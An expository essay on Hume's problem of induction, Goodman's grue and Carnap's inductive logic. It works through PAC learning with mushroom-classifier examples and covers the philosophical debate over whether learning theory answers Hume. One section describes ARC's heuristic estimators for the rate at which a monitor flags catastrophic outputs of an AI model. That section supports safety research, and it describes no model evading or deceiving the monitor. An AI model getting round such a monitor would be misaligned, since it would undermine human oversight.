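# PAC Learning as a Narrowing of the Problem of Induction, and Whether Heuristic Estimators Can Have a Similar Standard

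## The problem of induction and what it means to narrow it

The problem of induction is the question of what justifies inferring the unobserved from the observed. Every piece of bread a person has eaten so far has nourished them, so they expect the next piece to do the same. Scientific laws and medical trials rest on inferences of this kind, which philosophers call inductive. The philosopher David Hume raised the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and gave a shorter version in 1748, in the chapter *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. Philosophers have proposed many answers since, but none has won general agreement.

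Computer scientists who study learning mostly work on a narrower question than Hume's. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced what became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a learner must, with high probability, find a rule that makes few errors on new data from the same source as its examples. PAC learning doesn't answer Hume's question, but it gives a definite standard for whether a learning method succeeds. More recently, researchers have been designing algorithms that estimate what a neural network will do without proving it, and they would like a similar standard.

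### Hume's dilemma

Hume divided the objects of human reasoning into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Relations of ideas, such as the theorems of geometry, are true whatever the world contains, and denying one leads to contradiction. Matters of fact could have been otherwise. The claim that the sun will not rise tomorrow is presumably false, but it is intelligible. People infer matters of fact beyond what they see and remember by reasoning about cause and effect, and they learn causes only from experience. In Hume's example, Adam, with perfect reason but no experience, could not have worked out from the look of water that it would drown him.

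But experience covers only the cases we have observed. "This sort of bread has nourished me" and "this sort of bread will nourish me" are different propositions, and a reasoner needs something more to infer the second from the first. The obvious candidate is a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume asked what argument could support this principle, and he thought there were only two kinds to try.

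One kind of reasoning is demonstrative, meaning that it reaches conclusions nobody can deny without contradiction. The uniformity of nature is not such a conclusion. Something that looks exactly like snow could fall tomorrow and taste of salt, or burn. Trees could flourish in December and wither in June. These events are unlikely but not contradictory, so pure reasoning can prove Euclid's theorems but cannot prove that the next loaf of bread will nourish us.

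The other kind is an argument from experience, which says that nature has been uniform so far and will therefore go on being uniform. This inference itself goes from the observed to the unobserved, so the argument assumes what it is meant to show. Hume called this "going in a circle". The same circular reasoning could equally be used to defend counterinduction, the rule of expecting whatever has mostly happened to stop happening. Counterinduction has mostly failed in the past, so by its own standard we should expect it to succeed in the future. Some philosophers accept the circle anyway. David Papineau, for example, treats the argument as a consistency check for people who already reason inductively, and concedes that it will not persuade a sceptic.

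"Demonstrative" does not mean quite the same thing as "deductive", though modern readers often treat the two as synonyms. A deductive argument can reach a conclusion about bread if it starts from a premise about bread. If we assume that the next loaf will be like the earlier ones, it follows that the next loaf will nourish us, but we still have to justify the assumption. Theorems about learning are also deductions from assumptions that the theorems do not support.

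Hume was content for people to keep relying on past experience, as they do when they eat bread. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he wrote. He attributed the inference to custom, a habit of mind that works well but was not produced by argument. He also raised a puzzle that now sounds almost statistical. People draw a conclusion from a hundred uniform trials that they would not draw from one, although each of the hundred is just like the one. He could not find any reasoning that would support the conclusion from a hundred trials but not from one.

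### Grue, and one measure for everything

Even if we grant Hume's missing principle, that the future will resemble the past, we still need to know in which respects it will. A person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far should not expect to be under 40 on every future birthday.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem of induction in 1955 by inventing the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain time *t*, or if it is blue and not observed before *t*. Every emerald observed before *t* has been green, and is therefore also grue. "All observed emeralds are green, so all emeralds are green" has the same form as "all observed emeralds are grue, so all emeralds are grue", and the same emeralds are evidence for both. Yet for an emerald first observed after *t*, the first inference predicts green and the second predicts blue.

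We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition needs to mention a time depends on which predicates we start with. Suppose "bleen" describes things that are blue if observed before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before *t*, and bleen otherwise", and would find "green" the suspicious one. The form of the evidence doesn't favor either pair of predicates, so whoever draws the inference must already prefer some predicates to others.

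In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to settle all this at once by measuring partial entailment. Evidence *e* entails a hypothesis *h* when *h* holds in every possible state of the world in which *e* holds. Carnap measured the support *e* gives *h* as the share of those states in which *h* also holds, and the result depends on how the states are weighted. Suppose there are four objects, and each either has a property B or lacks it, so there are 16 possible states. If all 16 get the same weight, the support for the fourth object being B is 1/2, whether the first three all had B or all lacked it. Carnap rejected this weighting because under it experience never influences expectation. His preferred measure, *c\**, divides the weight equally among the five possible totals of Bs (zero to four), and then equally among the states with each total. The state in which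 all four are B gets 1/5, while each of the six states with two Bs gets only 1/30. Because uniform states get more weight, experience can now influence expectation. After three Bs the support for a fourth is 4/5, and in a larger collection, after a hundred Bs, the support for one more is 101/102.

Carnap admitted that nothing immediately visible in the definition of *c\** justified choosing it, only the consequences it led to. By 1952 he had replaced the single measure with a continuum of them, which differ in how quickly the observed frequency takes over from the starting weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes how much else became relative. Degrees of confirmation depended on the language in which a scientist described the world, so choosing between "green" and "grue" became a choice of language, to be made before applying the logic. Carnap also granted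 that, of any two inductive methods, each does better than the other in some possible world. In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that for any computable measure of this type there is some computable regularity that the measure will never lead us to accept, however many confirming instances we observe.

Machine learning has its own version of this result, one of the "no-free-lunch" theorems. If we give equal weight to every logically possible sequence of future events, every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of 1/2, the same as guessing. The equal weighting causes the problem here, as it did with the four objects. To beat guessing, a learner needs a bias toward some possibilities, and that bias cannot come entirely from the data.

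### Success relative to something

One response to the problem of induction is to judge a method by a *relativized success criterion*, a standard of success stated relative to choices made in advance, rather than ask for a method that is good without qualification. A program that learns from labelled specimens to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones can illustrate the parts of such a criterion.

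The **class** is the set of rules from which the program chooses, or against which its result is compared, such as all rules that combine cap colour, gill shape and smell. Gruesome rules are absent because nobody included them. The **distribution** is the mix of mushrooms in a particular forest, and the promise covers only new mushrooms from that mix. The **budget** is the number of specimens, or the computing time, that the program may use. The **tolerance** is how much error is acceptable, and sometimes also how often the whole procedure may fail because of an unlucky batch.

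A criterion can be nearly worthless if it leaves out a part. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach defended induction with a criterion that had no budget. He argued that if an event has a long-run frequency, someone who keeps predicting that it is close to the frequency seen so far will eventually home in on it. This is true, but infinitely many other rules also meet the criterion, including any rule that adds to the observed frequency a correction that shrinks toward zero. The criterion puts essentially no constraint on what any of these rules predicts in the short run, which is when people need the predictions.

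Some criteria also include a **rival** to be matched. Gerhard Schurz's "meta-induction" does without a distribution. It predicts a weighted average of the predictions made by a finite pool of methods, with more weight on methods that have been outperforming it. Whatever the data, its success rate converges to that of the best method in the pool. The proof requires no assumption about nature, but the success rate can still be terrible if every method in the pool is terrible.

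Hume would have asked for a reason for each of these choices. The requirement that new mushrooms come from the same forest is his Uniformity Principle, stated as a condition. Philosophers disagree about whether that is progress. Colin Howson held that related results, which are true only relative to a given set of hypotheses, do not address Hume's demand for grounds for a particular inference, while Daniel Steel held that they solve a significant part of Hume's problem. Howson seems right about what Hume asked, but people can check, dispute or weaken a stated condition, and Hume's principle in its general form was too vague for any of that.

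### Estimates that nobody has proved

Heuristic estimators raise a similar question within mathematics. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, defines a heuristic estimator as an algorithm, G, that takes a precisely specified quantity and a set of formal arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the quantity's value. ARC's toy example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120. With no arguments, G should guess 4.5 for each of the twenty digits, for a total of 90. A calculation showing that the digit for 101 is 5 should raise the guess to 90.5, and a further calculation showing that the digit for 102 is 4 should bring it back to 90. G does not search for arguments itself, just as a program that checks proofs does not find them. If an argument proves that the quantity lies between two bounds,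 G's guess should also lie between them.

For a neural network, the argument is an *explanation*, written π, which is a formal description of structure in the network's computation. It may be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a human. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses a deliberately simple case to show how such a description could be useful. An AI model receives inputs from some distribution, and a second program inspects each output and flags it if it is catastrophic. The task is to estimate how often the second program will flag an output.

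The standard method is *sampling*: run everything on random inputs and average the results. Suppose, though, that the explanation reveals two things. The flag goes up only when three separate conditions all hold, and the three are independent, meaning that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. If each holds with probability one in a million, multiplying gives 10⁻¹⁸. Finding the three separate probabilities takes about a million runs apiece, so roughly 3 million in all. Sampling the flag directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. At a million runs per second, that is three seconds against some thirty thousand years. (These are orders of magnitude. A million runs will turn up a one-in-a-million event about once, and quite often not at all, so a respectable estimate needs perhaps a hundred times more on both sides. The ratio stays the same.)

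All of the gain comes from assuming that the conditions are independent. The three probabilities alone are compatible with any answer from zero to one in a million, the value if the conditions always held together. If the true figure were one in a billion, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion, and 3 million runs would almost certainly contain no sign of it. The same kind of error occurs in simple cases. ARC gives the example of a small circuit that outputs 1 when both "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" hold, with each input a fair coin flip. Each half is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both halves use x₂. A good explanation would include the shared input, but it is unclear how anyone could know that an explanation includes everything that matters.

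The estimate raises a problem like Hume's, because it goes beyond what anyone has proved and no proof justifies the step. The two obvious ways to justify it also fail much as the two Hume considered do. A proof that the conditions are independent would justify it, but such proofs are mostly infeasible for large networks, and where they are available nobody needs a heuristic. A good track record on earlier problems would be encouraging, but inferring from those problems to the next one is an induction.

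The resemblance is limited because the flag's true frequency is a fixed mathematical fact, at least when the inputs are finite strings of bits, and anyone with enough time could find it by trying them all. Hume would have classed it as a relation of ideas, like the theorems of Euclid. The estimator only lacks computing time, whereas the person eating bread in Hume's example cannot observe the future. Sampling is also better justified than ordinary induction. ARC calls it inductive because it treats the inputs it has tried as representative of the rest, but the experimenter draws those inputs at random from a known distribution, so probability theory guarantees that they are representative with high probability, without any assumption that nature is uniform.

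The accuracy of sampling is usually measured by *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between an estimate and the true value. For an average over *n* independent runs, this equals the variance of a single run's output divided by *n*, so four times as many runs halve the typical error. Heuristic estimators had no comparable figure, and ARC says its earlier work had "no particular benchmark" for deciding when a method was good enough. ARC has since adopted sampling as the benchmark. It conjectures that an estimator that works from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time, and calls this the *matching sampling principle*.

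## Valiant's learner of conjunctions: the guarantee worked out

In the 1930s mathematicians worked out precise models of mechanical calculation, which led to a theory of what machines can compute. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) proposed to do the same for learning, by which he meant "knowledge acquisition in the absence of explicit programming". People can recognise a table, for example, without being able to write down how they do it. Valiant wanted to know which skills of this sort a machine could provably acquire in a feasible number of steps, meaning a number that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The work may grow fourfold or eightfold when the problem doubles in size, but it must not double with each added variable.

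Valiant restricted himself to concepts that a program can recognise from a list of yes/no properties. The learner gets its information from two routines. EXAMPLES returns a positive example of the concept, chosen at random according to how often each occurs in nature. The learner can also give ORACLE any input and find out whether it is an example of the concept. He suggested that in practice the oracle might be a human expert or a database of past observations.

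Conjunctions are rules of the form "yes if all of these conditions hold". They are one of the simplest classes of concepts, and a machine can learn them without the oracle.

### Crossing out conditions

Suppose the program that sorts edible mushrooms from poisonous ones records four properties of each specimen: whether it has a ring, grows on wood, bruises blue, and has a smell. In this forest, a mushroom is edible exactly when it grows on wood and does not bruise blue. This rule is invented for the example and is not safe to use on real mushrooms. The program is designed on the assumption that the correct rule is some conjunction of these properties and their negations, but it has to learn which one.

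The learner starts with a list of all eight possible conditions. Some of them contradict each other, so at first it rejects every specimen. For each edible specimen, it crosses out every condition that the specimen violates. It ignores poisonous specimens.

| Specimen | Properties | Conditions left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | ring, no ring, on wood, not on wood, bruises, does not bruise, smell, no smell |
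| 1, edible | ring, on wood, does not bruise, smell | ring, on wood, does not bruise, smell |
| 2, poisonous | ring, on wood, bruises, smell | no change |
| 3, edible | no ring, on wood, does not bruise, smell | on wood, does not bruise, smell |
| 4, edible | no ring, on wood, does not bruise, no smell | on wood, does not bruise |

Every edible mushroom grows on wood and does not bruise, so no edible specimen can make the program cross out either condition. Its list therefore always contains these two true conditions, perhaps with some superfluous ones. The superfluous conditions may make the program reject an edible mushroom, but the true ones keep it from ever accepting a poisonous one, so it can ignore the poisonous specimens.

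If the fourth specimen had not turned up, the program would still have required a smell and rejected every odourless edible mushroom. If these make up 1% of the mushrooms in the forest, the program's error is 1%. If none grow there, its error is zero, even though its rule is wrong.

Valiant used an urn of marbles to turn this observation into a guarantee. Suppose the marbles come in S types, in unknown proportions, and we want to keep drawing until the types we have seen make up at least 99% of the urn. As long as the unseen types make up more than 1%, each draw has more than a 1% chance of producing a new type, and this can happen at most S times. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to cover all but a fraction 1/h of the marbles, with probability at least 1 − 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. The bound holds for any proportions, because the types likely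 to be missed are rare and make up little of the urn.

In the mushroom program, crossing out a condition corresponds to finding a new type of marble. As long as the current list wrongly rejects more than a fraction 1/h of edible mushrooms, each new edible specimen has a greater than 1/h chance of removing a condition, and the program will run out of conditions to remove.

The same method works for richer rules, in which each condition may include up to a fixed number of alternatives, such as "has a ring or grows on wood". The program starts with every condition of that form and eliminates conditions as before. Valiant imagined a world where one robot has a rule of this kind for recognising elephants. It could teach the rule to all the other robots just by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appeared.

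### From Valiant's definition to the modern one

Valiant's paper is usually credited with the PAC model, but *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that Valiant's model was different. His learner sees only positive examples, may query an oracle, and must never say yes when the right answer is no. A modern PAC learner sees positive and negative examples, has no oracle, and may err in both directions. Valiant had already mentioned allowing errors in both directions as an option for other problems.

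The difference changes which classes are learnable. One class contains the rule "every input is a yes" and, for each input, the rule "every input except this one is a yes". A PAC learner can label every input a yes until it sees a no. Hanneke and colleagues proved that no learner in Valiant's model can learn this class with a polynomial number of examples and questions. Any unchecked input might be the exception, so the learner has to label almost all unchecked inputs a no to avoid a false yes.

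In the modern definition, which Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out in full, a hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if there are a learning algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) with the following property:

> For every rule f in H, every probability distribution D over the inputs, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, if the algorithm receives m(ε, δ) examples drawn independently from D and labelled by f, then with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a rule h such that Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for a new input x drawn from D.

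Servedio's version also limits the learner's running time and allows it to answer with rules from a different class than the one that contains f.

This definition puts the algorithm and the number of examples first, so the designer must choose them without knowing f or D. The guarantee must hold for every f in the class, not just on average over rules weighted by likelihood, so the designer doesn't need anything like the weights Carnap gave to possible states of the world. Scott Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 15*, calls this a trade in which Bayesians start from a probability distribution over hypotheses, while a PAC theorist puts the distribution over the data and prepares for the worst hypothesis in the class. The guarantee must also hold for every D, so the designer of the mushroom program doesn't need to know which mushrooms are common, though the distribution must be fixed.

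The two tolerances cover different kinds of failure. Ernest Davis, reviewing a later book by Valiant for SIAM News (2013), explained them with mammals. A learner that has never seen a platypus or an echidna might conclude that all mammals bear live young. This rule is approximately correct, since it is wrong only for platypuses and echidnas, and ε allows for errors of this kind. A very unlucky learner might see no mammals except platypuses and echidnas, and conclude that mammals lay eggs. That rule is wrong for almost all mammals, and δ allows for such bad luck.

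Davis then supposed that platypuses and echidnas really do make up 99.9% of the mammals the learner encounters. The egg-laying rule would be approximately correct, because the learner will keep encountering mostly these animals. The definition can allow any distribution because the training and test examples come from the same one.

### Why 500 examples are enough

The mushroom program is one case of a method that works for any finite class H, which is to return any rule in H that agrees with all the examples. At least one such rule always exists, because f itself agrees with them. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a short proof that this method works, in roughly the following steps.

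A rule is bad if its error is more than ε. The learner fails only if it returns a bad rule, and it can return a bad rule only if that rule happened to agree with all m examples.

The probability that a bad rule agrees with one random example is less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so the probability that it agrees with all m is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

The chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with all the examples is at most |H| e^(−εm).

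Requiring this to be no more than δ, and taking logarithms, gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The second step bears on Hume's puzzle about the hundred uniform trials. A rule that is wrong 5% of the time has a 95% chance of being right on one trial, but only a 0.6% chance of being right on all hundred. Anyone who assumes that the trials are independent draws from a fixed distribution therefore has a reason to trust a hundred more than one, though Hume would have asked what justifies that assumption.

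Suppose the mushroom program records 20 properties instead of four. A conjunction can require, forbid or omit each property, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion, plus the self-contradictory one that the program starts with. The natural logarithm of 3²⁰ is about 21.97. If ε and δ are both 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00, so m must be at least 20 × (21.97 + 3.00), or just under 500.

With 20 properties there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible kinds of mushroom. After 500 specimens the program has seen fewer than one in 2,000 of these kinds, but with 95% confidence it will be right about at least 95% of the mushrooms it meets later. Each bad rule has less than one chance in 72 billion of agreeing with all 500 specimens. There are at most 3.5 billion bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all 500 is less than 5%.

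Valiant's own count was looser. With the same tolerances and 20 properties, his theorem calls for about 64,000 positive examples, mainly because he used a loose upper bound on the number of possible conditions. With the actual number, 40, his urn formula gives about 1,700.

Greater confidence requires relatively few extra specimens. Reducing δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises the number only from 500 to 716. Greater accuracy requires many more, about 5,000 for an error of at most 0.5%. Recording 40 properties instead of 20 raises the number of possible kinds of mushroom to more than a trillion, but the program needs only 939 specimens.

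The number of specimens required is this small only because the class is small. There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible rules about mushrooms with 20 properties. If H contained all of them, the formula would require about 14.5 million specimens, nearly fourteen times the number of kinds of mushroom, which is another form of the no-free-lunch result.

A class can still be very rich. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of all rules that a programmer could write in C++ in at most a billion bits. That class is finite, and at the same tolerances the formula gives a sample size of about 14 billion examples, which is large but not astronomical. The formula counts only examples, though, and finding a rule that agrees with them may take far too much computing time when the class is rich.

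### Classes with infinitely many rules

When H is infinite, so is ln|H|, and the formula gives no finite bound. But some infinite classes are easy to learn. Suppose a mushroom is edible exactly when its cap is at least a certain width, which could be any number of centimetres. The learner can use the width of the narrowest edible cap in its sample as the cut-off. It then errs only on edible mushrooms with caps narrower than the cut-off.

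Some range of widths just above the true cut-off contains 5% of the forest's mushrooms. The learner's error can exceed 5% only if none of its specimens fell in that range. With 60 specimens, the chance of this is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So 60 specimens are enough, even though there are infinitely many possible cut-offs.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had found the right thing to count in 1971, thirteen years before Valiant's paper, while studying when observed frequencies converge to true probabilities. They counted the different ways the rules can label a finite set of points, rather than the rules themselves. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some rule in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

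Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1. A threshold can accept or reject any single cap, but with two caps of different widths, no threshold accepts the narrower and rejects the wider, so the class shatters no pair. Intervals, which accept caps between two widths, have dimension 2. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) used the example of learning which men have a "medium build", where the rule combines a range of heights with a range of weights. Such rules are rectangles in the plane and have dimension 4.

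In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters (one for a threshold, two for an interval, four for a rectangle), but this is not true in general. A counterexample is the set of rules "yes if sin(2πθx) is positive", which has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. If we write θ in binary, each doubling of x moves the digits one place to the left, and whole turns don't change a sine. So at each of the points x = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the sign depends on a single digit of θ, with the wave in the positive half of its cycle if the digit is 0 and in the negative half if it is 1.

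We can therefore get any set of labels by writing them as the binary digits of θ, with 0 for yes and 1 for no. For yes, no, no, yes, the digits are 0110, followed by a final 1 so that the wave isn't zero at any of the points. This makes θ = 0.40625, and the wave is positive at 1, negative at 2 and 4, and positive at 8. The same method works for any finite number of points, so this one-parameter class has infinite VC dimension.

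Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, where "learnable" refers only to the number of examples and not to computing time. For a class of dimension d, it is enough to find any rule in the class that agrees with

m = max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples. For thresholds, with both tolerances at 0.05, this comes to 1,284 examples, where the direct argument needed 60. A formula that covers every class is bound to be wasteful for some of them.

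Infinite dimension rules out learning because a class with infinite dimension shatters sets of every size. Suppose a class shatters a set of 1,000 points, and new inputs are equally likely to be any of these. After 500 examples, a learner has seen at most half the points, and every possible labelling of the others still fits some rule in the class. Whatever the learner does, it gets half of the unseen points wrong on average over those labellings, so for some target its expected error is at least 25%. The same argument works for any number of examples if the shattered set is twice as large.

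A finite VC dimension sharply limits how many ways a class can label a large set of points. There are 2^500 ways to label 500 caps of different widths, but thresholds can produce only 501 of them. In general, the number of ways a class of dimension d can label m points grows no faster than roughly m^d. A modified version of the proof for finite classes then works, using the number of labellings instead of the number of rules. Aaronson connects this with a familiar complaint about physical theories. If a theory could have accommodated whatever the next particle accelerator found, its class has a VC dimension at least as large as the number of observations, and the theory's fit to those observations is no reason to expect it to predict the next one.

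Some classes with infinite VC dimension can still be learned with a weaker guarantee. Convex polygons have infinite VC dimension because there is no limit on their number of sides, so no number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every polygon. Blumer and colleagues showed that an algorithm can still learn them efficiently if the number of examples may depend on how many sides the target has.

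### When no rule in the class is right

Everything so far assumes that some rule in H labels every input correctly, which is often unrealistic. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different. In that case, no rule based only on colour and softness could label both correctly.

*Agnostic* PAC learning drops the assumption. D becomes a distribution over inputs and labels together, and with probability at least 1 − δ the learner must return a rule h whose error is at most ε worse than that of the best rule in the class:

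error(h) ≤ min error(h′) + ε, where h′ ranges over H.

Here we judge the learner against the best conjunction in the class, and we no longer assume that the truth is in the class. If the best conjunction misclassifies 30% of mushrooms, a learner that misclassifies 35% has succeeded.

The crossing-out method fails in this setting. If someone mislabels a single poisonous mushroom as edible, the program may cross out a condition that it needed, and it has no way to restore it. An agnostic learner instead counts how many mistakes each rule makes on the sample and picks the rule with the fewest. This works if every rule's rate of mistakes on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given rule is further off than that is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding up these chances over the whole class, as before, gives

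m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

For conjunctions of 20 properties, this is about 20,500 examples instead of 500. The increase comes from the ε². One counterexample is enough to eliminate a rule that is supposed to be perfect, but it takes many examples to tell an error rate of 30% from one of 35%. A finite VC dimension is still necessary and sufficient for a class to be learnable in the agnostic setting. MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension* presents this as the fundamental theorem of statistical learning.

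### What the guarantee takes for granted

In *Probably Approximately Correct*, Valiant (2013) says that guarantees of this kind assume that future examples are drawn from the same distribution as past ones and that there is a learnable regularity.

The definition assumes that the future is drawn like the past, because a single distribution D supplies both the examples and the new inputs. This assumption takes the place of the Uniformity Principle, and so it sets aside Hume's central question. Valiant acknowledges that induction "is not logically fail-safe" and that nobody should expect good generalisation if the world suddenly changes. Servedio compares the learner in that situation to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

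The proof also assumes that the examples are independent of one another. A learner that receives the same mushroom 500 times has seen only one specimen. Theorists can weaken this condition to some extent. Aaronson cites a result of Aldous and Vazirani that a kind of PAC learning is still possible when the examples form a Markov chain, in which each example depends on the one before it. But the proof still needs some assumption about how the examples arise.

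PAC learning assumes that a learnable regularity exists by requiring that f belongs to H and that H is small enough, in size or in VC dimension. If a coin toss decided each label, there would be nothing to learn. The assumption sets aside the question of why the world should contain regularities simple enough for us to find. In agnostic learning, the guarantee is that the learner will roughly match the best rule in H, and this holds even for coin tosses. But the best rule is then wrong half the time, so the guarantee is useful only if a regularity exists.

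Each premise covers part of Goodman's question about the respects in which the future will resemble the past. A reader of Aaronson's blog asked whether PAC learning solves the grue paradox or just assumes it away. Aaronson replied in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 15* that a learner always has to restrict the class somehow, and that limiting the complexity of the rules will exclude grue-like ones once they become complicated enough. He is right about the complicated ones, but the rule for "grue" is only slightly longer than the rule for "green", and a reasonable class might well contain both.

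For Goodman's emeralds, the shared distribution seems to matter more. Suppose every emerald in the sample comes from before the time *t*. If later emeralds come from the same distribution, practically all of them will also be from before *t*, where "green" and "grue" give the same answer. A learner that picks "grue" therefore loses almost no accuracy. If emeralds start to come from after *t*, the distribution has changed and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem thus holds whether the learner picks "green" or "grue", and it can't be used to predict the colour of an emerald after *t*.

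The tolerances set aside another part of Hume's question. Hume asked about the next loaf of bread, whereas the guarantee concerns the share of loaves the learner will get wrong. The learner can't tell which of its answers are among the wrong 5%, or whether its sample was one of the unlucky ones. Valiant accepted an even stronger limitation in 1984, writing that a learned rule needs to agree with the teacher's only on natural inputs and that its behaviour on unnatural ones is irrelevant. He added that thought experiments about unnatural situations may therefore be meaningless. That would apply to many thought experiments in philosophy, possibly including grue.

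In the 2013 book, Valiant explains why he is content with the narrower question. Children who have seen a few apples and a few balls can sort new ones correctly, even when both are round and red, and they agree with one another although they have seen different examples. He regards this as a reproducible natural phenomenon, like apples falling from trees, and thinks a scientist can try to explain it without accounting for everything philosophers have meant by "induction". He follows the example of Alan Turing, who defined computation mathematically in 1936 without trying to capture every sense the word had at the time. Such an explanation can show how children generalise in a world where both premises hold, but it gives them no reason to believe that the premises will hold tomorrow.

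## Harman and Kulkarni's proposal: does the guarantee answer Hume?

Valiant left Hume's question to the philosophers. In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni argued that the mathematics of learning gives one sort of response to the problem of induction. The philosophy journal *Abstracta* devoted its *Special Issue III* (2009) to the book, with a summary by Harman and Kulkarni, four commentaries and their reply.

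Harman and Kulkarni start by asking what would justify a method of inference. On one popular view, people can justify a method only by adjusting their methods and beliefs to each other until the two fit, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Harman and Kulkarni agree that people reason this way, but they think the results are fragile and unreliable. They would rather measure how likely a method is to lead to correct conclusions, as statistical learning theory does. That theory grew out of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work and now includes PAC learning.

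Harman and Kulkarni examine a formal version of *enumerative induction*, which infers "all swans are white" from "every swan so far has been white". The reasoner begins with a set of rules and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. This is how an agnostic PAC learner works, so the same guarantee applies when the set has finite VC dimension and old and new cases come independently from one distribution. They can therefore prove when this kind of induction is reliable, without appealing to its past successes, which avoids the circle Hume described.

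A reasoner who doesn't want to commit to one small set of rules can use Vapnik's method of structural risk minimization. The reasoner arranges sets of rules in an infinite sequence of rising VC dimension, then weighs each rule's fit to the data against how late in the sequence it appears. With a suitable sequence, the error approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve as the number of examples grows. But no number of examples fixed in advance is enough to bring the error close to that minimum for every distribution. Reichenbach's defence of induction likewise gives no number of examples that is always enough.

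### Objections from the symposium

Glenn Shafer, who works on the foundations of probability, doubted that old and new cases often come from one distribution. He pointed out that this doubt goes back to the beginnings of the mathematics. In 1703 Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz that if, among pairs of a younger and an older person, the younger had outlived the older in 1,000 cases and died first in 500, one could safely call the first outcome twice as probable as the second. Leibniz replied that "new diseases attack mankind", and that no number of past deaths limits what nature may do later.

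According to Shafer, the data sets on which researchers compare learning methods generally fail statistical tests of the assumption that the order of the cases doesn't matter. Researchers therefore shuffle the cases before applying methods that rely on this assumption. Shuffling mixes later cases into the training examples, so a good score no longer shows that a method can predict later cases from earlier ones.

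Harman and Kulkarni answered that some real tasks, such as reading handwritten zip codes, fit the assumption, and that the theory works well enough when conditions change slowly. They are probably right about zip codes. But people expect handwriting to keep changing slowly only because it has done so in the past, so this answer relies on an induction that the theorem does not cover.

The philosopher of science Michael Strevens made the most probing criticism. He grouped statistical learning theory with other approaches that justify a method by proving that it converges, and he found these approaches both pessimistic and daring.

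The pessimism lies in preferring a slow method that cannot fail in any possible world to a fast one that fails in a few. The nearest-neighbour rule, for example, has guarantees of this sort. It classifies a new case by looking up the most similar known cases. Strevens asked what a science would look like if this rule were its final theory. It would consist of an ever-growing data bank, without laws or causal models.

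The daring concerns what people may believe before the method reaches the truth. Strevens imagined a traveller about to board an aircraft. Most of us would like to tell the traveller that there is very good reason to think the theory of aerodynamics is true, or at least accurate. On the view Strevens was criticising, we can say only that the theory came from a method that will eventually lead to the truth.

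"Eventually" is a little unfair to PAC learning, which fixes the number of examples in advance, but a version of the complaint still applies. The guarantee concerns what will probably happen, as judged before anyone draws the sample. Sterkenburg (2023) warns in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that it strictly implies nothing about the particular rule the learner ends up with, except that a reliable method selected it. Suppose half the mushrooms in a forest have rings, and a sample of 500 happens to contain none with a ring. 95% of possible samples would still have led to a good rule, but a forester who looked at this sample would have little confidence in it.

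Strevens also observed that the target of learning need not be the truth. If 70% of papayas with a certain colour and softness are tasty, the rule with the fewest errors calls all of them tasty. A learner can therefore converge on a rule that is useful but false.

Harman and Kulkarni replied that a learning method offers an account of "one kind of evidential support": the data, together with the features of a new case, support the classification that the method gives it. This names the relation Strevens was asking about but gives him no reason to rely on it. They also said they had not meant to offer a complete theory of induction. The philosopher Paul Thagard had objected that scientists infer the existence of electrons and viruses because they want to understand why things happen, and Harman and Kulkarni agreed that their theory covers only part of scientific reasoning. They described the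 traditional problem as "what can we show a priori about induction?" Their theorems clearly help with that question. But Hume wanted a reason to expect the next loaf to nourish him, and everything they can show a priori is conditional.

### A target for every learner to miss

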